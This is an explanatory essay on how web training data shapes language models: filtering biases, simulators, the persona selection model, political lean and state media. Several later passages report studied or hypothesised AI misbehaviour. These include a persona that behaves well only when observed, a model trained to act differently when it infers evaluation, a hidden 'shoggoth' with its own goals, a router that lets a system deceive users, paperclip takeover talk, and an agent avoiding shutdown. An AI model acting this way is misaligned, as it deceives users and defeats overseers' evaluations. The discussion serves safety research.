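Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on popular stories at the South Korean news portal Naver between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote about half of the comments, and dominated politics more than any other subject. A classifier labelled 15.2% of comments from the most active 1% as hateful, compared with 5.8% from the least active 40%. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation on Reddit between how much an account posted and how toxic it was. The Naver data covers only the most visible comments on the most-read news, where people are likely to argue, so the Reddit result is probably a better guide to forums in general.

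Text can also make people seem angrier than they were. The psychologist William J. Brady asked people on Twitter how outraged they felt as they posted, then asked others to judge the posts. The readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported.

Companies, governments and universities publish enormous amounts of dull writing, which dilutes the quarrels in a web corpus. Google Patents, for example, contributed more text to C4 than any other website. Reporting bias is more likely to distort subjects that people mention mainly when something goes wrong, because the training text contains few accounts of the ordinary case.

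### What C4's blocklist removed

C4 is now an old corpus, but Google's rules for building it were public, so Dodge and colleagues could rebuild it with and without its word blocklist and see exactly what the blocklist removed.

The filtering started with 1.1 billion English pages from April 2019. Google's rules other than the blocklist, mostly about form, language and repetition, reduced these to 395 million. Google then removed every page that contained any entry from the blocklist, a public file called the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words. The list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, some of which the people they target have reclaimed.

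This step cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the pages it removed were about three times as long as those it kept. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and one such word was enough to remove a medical article or a court ruling.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

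They next checked how the rule affected pages that mention particular identities, using 22 search patterns and a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

PMI is zero when mentioning an identity makes no difference to a page's chance of removal, and it rises as removal becomes more likely. If the list removed 8% of all pages but 40% of those containing some word, the ratio inside the brackets would be 5. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", had the highest scores, well above words for race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that the team read, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. These figures suggest that most of the removed pages with these words were offensive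 or sexual, but that the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

To identify dialect, the team used a model trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data on race. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned. These labels are based on wording and don't establish who wrote a page. They may also be less reliable for text longer than the tweets the model was trained on.

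Of the pages left in C4, 97.8% were in white-aligned English and only 0.07% in African American English. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English, but without it their share would still have been only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage came earlier, from who publishes web pages, what dialect they choose to write in and which pages the other filtering rules kept.

### Quality filters

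Developers have since replaced blocklists with classifiers that score a page by how closely it resembles good writing. Gururangan and colleagues tested one of the first, the filter OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3, by rebuilding it from OpenAI's description. The filter uses a text's words and short phrases to estimate how likely the text is to come from a set of books, Wikipedia articles and pages linked from Reddit rather than from a random sample of Common Crawl.

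They needed similar writing from many places, so they collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They scored every article and matched 968 of the schools to local data on income, education and population. Newspapers from larger schools, from cities, and from places with more graduates and more expensive homes scored higher.

Each effect was small. Doubling the local price of a home was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. But these advantages often occur together. The study estimates that a school newspaper in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000 would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. All the factors in the analysis together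 explained 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter's scores depended mostly on other things.

Subject matter also affected the score. Among opinion articles, a piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the difference between places may therefore come from what students chose to cover. Accuracy made no detectable difference, as the filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable news sites and from sites that fact-checkers rate as unreliable.

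It's unclear whether newer filters favour the same writing. The classifiers for DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 learned partly from chatbot conversations and from answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where "you" is common and news reports are rare. They could easily reverse the penalty for addressing the reader. They could also favour the same towns for a new reason, since Reddit's users are unusually well educated and schools teach clear explanation. Scoring the school newspapers with a current classifier would test this directly.

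Toxicity filters can favour some dialects too. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Maarten Sap and others, which found that Perspective's scores matched the views of annotators who tend to see African American English as more toxic. A developer who removes everything above a fixed Perspective score may therefore lose harmless writing in that dialect.

### Does a bigger corpus help?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, makes the best-known argument against relying on scale. It argues that a corpus's size doesn't guarantee diversity, because people drop out at every stage. Some have no internet access, some leave a site after harassment or never feel welcome there, and others write on small blogs that crawlers seldom reach. Filters then remove more of what remains. Collecting more text in the same way repeats these losses on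 a larger scale.

Their other concern was that a trained model keeps the views of the period when people wrote its corpus, even after society has moved on. They gave the example of Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people became fuller and appeared sooner, and a model trained before that change would have learned from the thinner record. They feared that widespread use of such models would help keep older views in place. They recommended that developers choose their text deliberately and collect no more than they can document.

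The work on C4 and on school newspapers supports the claim about diversity, at least for the filters it examined. But the amount of text matters as well as the proportion. Even 0.07% of C4 is about 250,000 pages, and a larger corpus would contain more. Since a model learns to predict text from what comes before it, it can learn a rare dialect without often producing it. A larger corpus can therefore help a model recognise a group's writing, though it does much less to make that writing the model's default.

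The concern about time has partly weakened because developers now train new models often and on recent crawls, but the data still includes old text. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages dated from the decade before the crawl, and most of the rest were 10 to 20 years old. A new model learns from all those years together, so text reflecting a recent change in opinion may be only a small part of its training data.

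Choosing text by hand also has problems. Gururangan and colleagues share many of Bender and Gebru's concerns, but they point out that professional archivists have preferences too, and that colonial archives often kept the colonisers' account of events and left out everyone else's. They argue that no corpus can be neutral, so developers should say what each one is for and why they chose its sources. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, goes further and expresses the hope that developers will build models on different data for different communities, instead of seeking one standard of quality for everybody.

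## How does one model learn so many conflicting voices?

Even a carefully filtered corpus contains writers who contradict one another, and training fits a single set of weights to all of them. Base models still write in distinct voices, rather than averaging everyone's tone and opinions, because their predictions depend on how the text begins.

### Why the result isn't an average person

Suppose half the reviews of a film call it superb and half call it dreadful. A model that has learned these reviews well gives each word a probability of about one half. Training averages the reviewers' probabilities rather than their opinions, so each review the model writes calls the film either superb or dreadful. It doesn't call the film "fairly good", since no reviewer wrote that.

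We can describe this by writing the base model's prediction as a mixture over kinds of author:

p(y|x) = Σ p(a|x) p(y|x,a)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation, and the sum runs over every kind of author a. The term p(a|x) is the probability that this kind of author wrote x, and p(y|x,a) is the probability that such an author would continue x with y. By Bayes' rule, p(a|x) is that kind of author's share of the relevant text times the probability that they would write x, scaled so that the values for all kinds of author add up to one.

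Suppose trolls wrote 2% of the text on some subject, and a certain sneering opening is 200 times likelier to come from a troll than from anyone else. The probability that a troll is writing is then

(0.02 × 200) ÷ (0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 1) = 4 ÷ 4.98 ≈ 0.80

so the model should continue as a troll about 80% of the time. After an opening that trolls and other people are equally likely to write, the figure is 2%. After an opening that is 200 times less likely from a troll, it is about one in 10,000. A small toxic share can therefore dominate in some contexts and barely show in others.

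Filtering changes these numbers less than we might hope. If a developer removes nine-tenths of the trolls' text, the 80% falls to 29%, but an opening ten times more typical of trolls raises it back to 80%.

The probabilities also shift as the model writes, because every token it adds becomes part of x, so one chance word near the start can set the tone of the whole passage. Suppose the chance of a troll starts at 2% and the model picks a word that trolls use 50 times as often as other people. The chance rises to about 50%, and a second word that trolls use 20 times as often raises it to about 95%.

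### Does the network keep track of the author?

The formula is an idealisation. Any set of predictions can be written as a mixture of some kind, so the formula alone doesn't explain how a network works. *R²A* (2026), a paper on making models take on a specified persona, uses a version with an integral in place of the sum, and notes that a model need not have separate modules for selecting a persona and acting it out. People also don't come in fixed kinds, since the same person writes differently when angry. The formula describes a real network only if something inside that network tracks who is writing and affects what it predicts next.

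Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors (A-authors) believed one set of statements, a third (B-authors) believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and contained ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

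The network had learned to represent the author, and that representation affected what it wrote. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and 36% fitted only an author who held both sets of beliefs. A network that had learned an average author would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by A-authors, it wrote like an A-author 89% of the time.

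The trained network contradicted itself from one article to the next, so Andreas argues that it had no beliefs of its own about the invented world, although it could imitate someone who did. The same should hold for a base model trained on people who disagree. If so, the question of what a base model thinks about immigration has no answer until some text indicates who is speaking.

Experiments on real text give similar but messier results. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and others, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the trained network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted high or low ratings with 92% accuracy. Holding the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

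Another of Andreas's examples comes from Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who wrote questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories on other subjects. Neither of these prompts gave any facts about the questions, so the model must already have learned many of the right answers, and the prompt changed which sort of author it imitated.

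Professor Smith was still wrong 42% of the time, and models of that period often lost track of the author they were writing as. One wrote as someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then said she had always made it when they were a child. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but the formula still only approximates what they do.

### From simulators to the Assistant

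The pseudonymous writer janus gave this idea its best-known name in *Simulators* (2022). The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people and objects alike without having any aims. The model is the simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. A simulacrum can have goals and make plans, but it may vanish when the scene changes, and the same model will just as readily write its enemy. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make the characters wiser, since a good predictor must also predict what foolish people write.

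On this point, janus's account is better than the mixture formula, which suggests that an opening selects one author from a fixed set. Most openings people give a model never appeared in its corpus. The model can still write a medieval monk's complaint about a broadband router, because it has learned how traits, settings and ways of speaking combine. Removing every text by a certain kind of person may therefore not stop a model from writing like one, if enough of these elements remain in other texts.

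A base model can also act as a chatbot. Marks and colleagues describe how Amanda Askell and others made a rudimentary assistant in 2021 by placing fourteen example conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. The examples made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

In *the void* (2025), another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues that developers never properly decided who this assistant is. They specified a few traits, such as being helpful and harmless, and the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about chatbots. A short list of virtues can also have odd implications. Nostalgebraist remarks that we would worry about the upbringing of a person who went around announcing that their parents had raised them to be helpful and harmless.

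### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah combined these ideas into the persona selection model, crediting Andreas, janus and nostalgebraist among others. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of the behavior users see.

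The account also predicts that training a model to give a certain answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in bad behavior spreads to unrelated subjects.

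In its strictest form, this view treats fine-tuning as evidence about who the Assistant is:

new odds = old odds × how much better one persona predicts the training answers than the other

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, used a model of this kind in a reply to nostalgebraist, with only two personas, one good and one bad. He guessed that more discussion of AI risk in the corpus might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, a factor of about four, whereas post-training shifts them by many orders of magnitude more. If post-training favoured the good persona by a million to one, an initial factor of four would make no practical difference.

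This works only if the two personas behave differently during training. A bad persona that behaves well whenever it might be observed would predict the training answers as well as the good one does, so post-training would not change the odds that pretraining had set between them. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit raised the related worry that intense post-training might entrench a persona used to surveillance and "really fluent in doublethink". Vivek Hebbar doubted that training is Bayesian enough for arguments like Hubinger's to work. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict form is too strong for the evidence.

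### How good is the evidence?

The Assistant's internal patterns resemble those for some characters in novels and forum threads, which suggests that post-training didn't build it from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' activations that they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The same axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent such people. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the Assistant's end, the model seemed to lose track of being an AI.

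*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined when such directions form. The researchers extracted directions for character traits from copies of a model saved during pretraining, some of them early on, and found that these directions could still steer the finished, post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can read emotion from a base model's activations as accurately as from a post-trained model's. This is weaker support, because a model needs to represent emotion to follow a story, regardless of what character the Assistant ends up with.

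*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much 57 persona attributes affect a model's answers on three tasks. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the differences between genders shrank in all three tasks. The effects mostly kept their direction, as the persona selection model would predict, but training changed their strength unevenly. *Tracing Persona Vectors* concludes that post-training only adjusts how strongly a model expresses a persona, which seems too simple given these results.

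Marks and colleagues point out that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find a disproportionate number of the older patterns.

More evidence comes from models that are trained on descriptions of an AI and then act like it. In 2023, Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. It is not very surprising that a model can play a part from a description. A 2025 experiment by Hua and others comes closer to the Assistant itself. They trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data the code expects) only when someone is evaluating it. The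 model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

The persona selection model also explains why models sometimes talk as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. It's hard to see why a developer would reward either claim, but both are ordinary things for a person to say. When Claude writes "our ancestors" in an answer about sugar, though, it may simply be repeating a common phrase.

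Claude's "secret goal" of making paperclips is another example. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would favour that goal, so the obvious source is stories and essays about AI. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

Researchers had already seen the behavior in all these examples, and the theory can accommodate much contrary evidence. Models sometimes state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out internally that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. People rarely behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network portrays a competent character badly, as an author who is bad at arithmetic might write a mathematician who gets a sum wrong. That is plausible, but few observations can count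 against the theory if human-like behavior supports it and strange behavior is explained as poor acting. Predictions made before an experiment would be a better test.

### What stands behind the persona?

All of this leaves open whether anything besides the Assistant has aims. In the shoggoth picture, the network is a monster and the Assistant is a mask it wears. The network has its own goals, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. It might stop playing the Assistant in unusual circumstances, or it could keep playing the role but distort the Assistant's behavior to serve its own goals.

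The opposing view is that the network is a neutral simulator, running the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. In this view, any goals belong to the character. Post-training may change which characters appear, or add something like a content filter, but it doesn't create a second agent.

janus had argued against a milder version of the shoggoth, a suggestion by the writer Gwern that the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid shutdown. *Simulators* finds no sign of this and no reason to expect it, because the model's own output isn't part of its pretraining. The model predicts text that already exists, and nothing scores the consequences of what it writes.

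*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* replies that a model's output does affect later models. If a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces whatever computation produced it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of crawled pages now contain AI text, so this loop is certainly possible. But it favours text that spreads, and a phrase or habit can spread without anything inside the network having a goal of spreading it.

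Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, a router, which is a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to play. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If developers trained it to answer well in general but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice. Or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth, so the system as a whole would deceive its users even though neither character lied. A test that looked only for dishonesty in the characters might miss this.

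Some simple experiments count against both extremes. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. If there were a shoggoth with stable aims, we might expect to see signs of those aims when the Assistant is absent, but usually there are none.

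Another test used a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program to help poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability near 50%.

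A purely neutral simulator should have treated the coin as fair, so the result rules one out, but we can't tell from it what the network is doing instead. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other characters.

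### Can reinforcement learning create something new?

janus's best argument for a neutral simulator concerns pretraining, and it stops applying once developers use reinforcement learning. At that stage the model produces its own text, and training does reward it for the results. Reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behavior without any human example. In 2017, David Silver and others trained networks that started from random weights to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, with no record of human games. Whatever those networks were doing, they weren't imitating a character from a text. If developers train language models long enough on code, mathematics and computer tasks, the result could be behavior that no character in the corpus ever had.

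Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen but suggest that it may not have happened yet, partly because post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The evidence is mixed. One 2025 study they cite, by Guo and others, found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but another, by Donoway and others, found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

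Their other reason is that adapting an existing character is probably an easier way to get high reward than building a new kind of agent. A pretrained model can already simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals in all sorts of settings, and most post-training rewards things that a knowledgeable, decent person might do. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb into wings, flippers and hands.

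The argument is weaker for work that no person does, such as interpreting raw data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Marks and colleagues expect much longer post-training to give other kinds of agency more room to develop. They say developers greatly increased post-training during 2025 without the persona selection model seeming to become a worse guide, but they call this an intuition and report no measurement.

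In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' personas seem to be getting less coherent even as the models become more capable. This is one experienced user's impression, and a less coherent persona doesn't necessarily mean that something else has taken over.

The forelimb comparison also allows for a slower change than the shoggoth picture suggests. A bat's wing is still a forelimb, but it doesn't work as a hand. Reinforcement learning might likewise keep reshaping the Assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the corpus, without a second agent ever appearing. Under their theory, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior in an assistant to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which they hope researchers can learn to recognise inside the network from examples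 in human writing. Those examples would be a poor guide to an Assistant that had drifted far enough from any human character.

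## What picture of people and politics do models take from the text?

A base model's answers depend on who seems to be speaking, so researchers who want to measure its outlook have to choose a prompt and a set of questions, then collect enough answers to see a pattern. Post-trained models are easier to question because they answer as the Assistant by default, but the Assistant's opinions may come from the web text or from the developer's later training.

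### How chatbots answer political questions

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to leading chatbots and checked whether each answer gave only a left-leaning position, only a right-leaning one, or both sides. ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time, according to *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives figures of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still took the left's side more often than the right's.

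These percentages depend on which side a chatbot takes and how often it takes one. Claude presented both sides in the other 57% of cases, so whenever it took a side, it took the left's. ChatGPT took an exclusively right-leaning position only once. The two chatbots therefore lean in similar directions, and the gap between 80% and 43% comes mostly from how often they take a side, a habit developers can teach in post-training.

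How far left a model seems also depends on who it is compared with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. On its scale, strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored on the Democratic side of zero. The models looked more moderate when the researchers compared them with legislators and judges. The prompt told each model to pretend to be an American, so the answers may partly reflect what the model has learned about Americans' opinions.

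### The politics of the corpus

Some of this lean is already in the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six open datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them decided the label when they disagreed. More than nine in ten documents were neutral, and most of those were not about politics.

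| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

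The true gap is probably wider. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the ones it missed as neutral. Correcting for precision and recall, as with the hate-speech figures earlier, raises Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.3. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, which needs no classifier, and found the same imbalance in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

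Many left-leaning and right-leaning documents covered the same subjects, such as the federal government, climate and relations with China. But minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing came up more in left-leaning documents, while markets, Christianity, gun laws and abortion came up more in right-leaning ones. A model may therefore learn about some subjects mainly from one side.

Olmo 3's post-training data contains less political content than its pretraining data, but the political content it does contain leans further left. Left-leaning documents make up 64% of the political documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining data, and 86% of those in the supervised fine-tuning set.

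### How much of the lean comes from each stage?

Ceron and colleagues also tested the models trained on these datasets. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. They worded each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, combined these with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model's answers consistently support or oppose a policy, and a score near 0 means that they switch between support and opposition.

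The post-trained versions of Olmo 3 gave answers that favored a larger welfare state, environmental protection and liberal social policy, and opposed restrictive migration policy and free-market economics. This result held across so many wordings that it is among the best evidence that a model has a stable political outlook. Most models' answers showed almost no consistent position on law and order.

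The Olmo 3 base model leaned in the same directions, but more weakly. It had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues, and Pythia, an older base model, had none on four of them. Base models often fail to answer the question, so a weak score may reflect failed answers as much as moderate views.

To compare the models with their training data, the researchers scored each dataset on each issue:

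stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 75 support it and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. Across the eight issues, the Olmo 3 base model's scores correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3's. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's scores correlated at 0.96 with those of its fine-tuning data.

These correlations don't show whether a model took its views from its own corpus. Each rests on only eight points, and the pretraining corpora resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model trained on one would probably match the others almost as well. Ceron and colleagues themselves say that the link is not evidence of cause.

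An earlier experiment provides causal evidence that a corpus can change a model's politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of news and social media posts. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. Most of the shifts were small, so a modest amount of partisan text does not seem to easily overturn what a model has already learned. Text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 moved the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

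These results suggest that the direction of a model's political lean comes from pretraining, while post-training makes its answers firmer and affects how often it takes a side. This conclusion relies heavily on Olmo 3, the only one of the three model families for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every stage. Grok's results also fit, since The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same web data as its rivals. But The Decoder also suggests that Grok may have trained on its rivals' outputs, which would carry over the effects of their post-training.

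### State media

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures differed with both the language of the prompt and the region the model came from. A developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, so the causes of these differences are hard to separate in commercial systems.

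In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, six studies published in Nature in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of training data. They first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for Chinese-language documents that shared distinctive five-word sequences with material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, which is about 41 times the match rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%.

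Commercial models also seem to have learned from state media. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web text.

The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, additional pretraining on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected if the articles had made no difference. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese, because they share some tokens with it.

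Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who didn't know which language an answer came from, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries with one dominant language, models were also more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. In countries with a free press, the local language made little difference.

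The last result is a correlation and could have other causes. A country without a free press may publish less criticism of any kind, and some citizens may sincerely agree with their government. The Llama experiment shows that state media can produce the effect, but it concentrated the articles at the end of training, whereas a normal corpus mixes them with other text. State media is still a convincing part of the explanation, especially since it is so common in text about Chinese politics. A question in Chinese also makes the model more likely to continue as someone who writes in Chinese, so it draws more heavily on Chinese-language text.

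The studies show that models can complete some propaganda phrases and that their answers are more favourable in Chinese than in English, though the Chinese answers can still be critical. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, a September 2026 article in Prospect, brought the research to a wider audience, but its report that models of all kinds "routinely returned government-sponsored propaganda" goes further than the studies support.

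The Chinese government can also influence models built in China more directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Those rules can't directly explain the pattern in Claude or ChatGPT, which American companies built.

State media make up a small share of the training data for most languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 118 million articles. These outlets supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017.

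They supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages, far less than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues matched web addresses, so they would have missed a state news story reprinted on a commercial site, which Waight and colleagues could catch by matching the wording.

State media supplied a much larger share of pages in smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. More than half of the state-media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian came from government-controlled outlets. State media also supplied 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those came from independent broadcasters.

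The mix of English state-media pages has also changed, with the share from government-controlled outlets rising from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 classification for every year, which counts the publisher of Voice of America as government-controlled for the first time. Under the 2022 classification, the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The recent jump came mainly because independent outlets began to block web crawlers while most controlled outlets did not. When an independent outlet keeps its journalism out of training data, a larger share of the remaining state news comes from governments that want models trained on theirs.

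### Do models think people are better than they are?

The clearest early test found that GPT-4's picture of people was favourable, despite how much quarrelling there is online. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. They gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 real experiments in 12 countries and asked it to estimate how 1,000 people would choose.

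In the 94 standard games, people gave away an average of 30.6% of the money, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. The error was largest at the extremes. In the experiments that reported every choice, 8.5% of people gave away everything and 34.7% gave nothing, but GPT-4 predicted about 22% for each. When the rules also let players take money from the other person, players took more than they gave on balance, while GPT-4 predicted that they would give more than they took.

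Capraro and colleagues suggest two explanations. The training text may describe people too kindly, or RLHF may have taught the model to speak well of them. They tested only chatbots, so their results can't distinguish between them. Testing a base model with the same instructions would help.

Models can also overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles, and compared the predictions with real choices on nearly 10,000 problems (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, 2025). For example, a 50% chance of $12 is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value will choose it over a certain $5, but many people would prefer the $5.

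When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximised expected value, but at only 0.48 with the choices people actually made. Its answers came closer to people's actual choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

This result depends heavily on the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the expected-value choice fell to 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. Asking a model to reason about a gamble prompts it to do the arithmetic, which may explain the result better than a settled belief that people are rational. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the training text is the cause, because editors remove mistakes from published writing and so make people look more logical than they are.

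Another of their experiments gives this idea some support. They showed models what a person had chosen from several sets of objects and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew from the same choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, and a model could have picked up this assumption from their writing.

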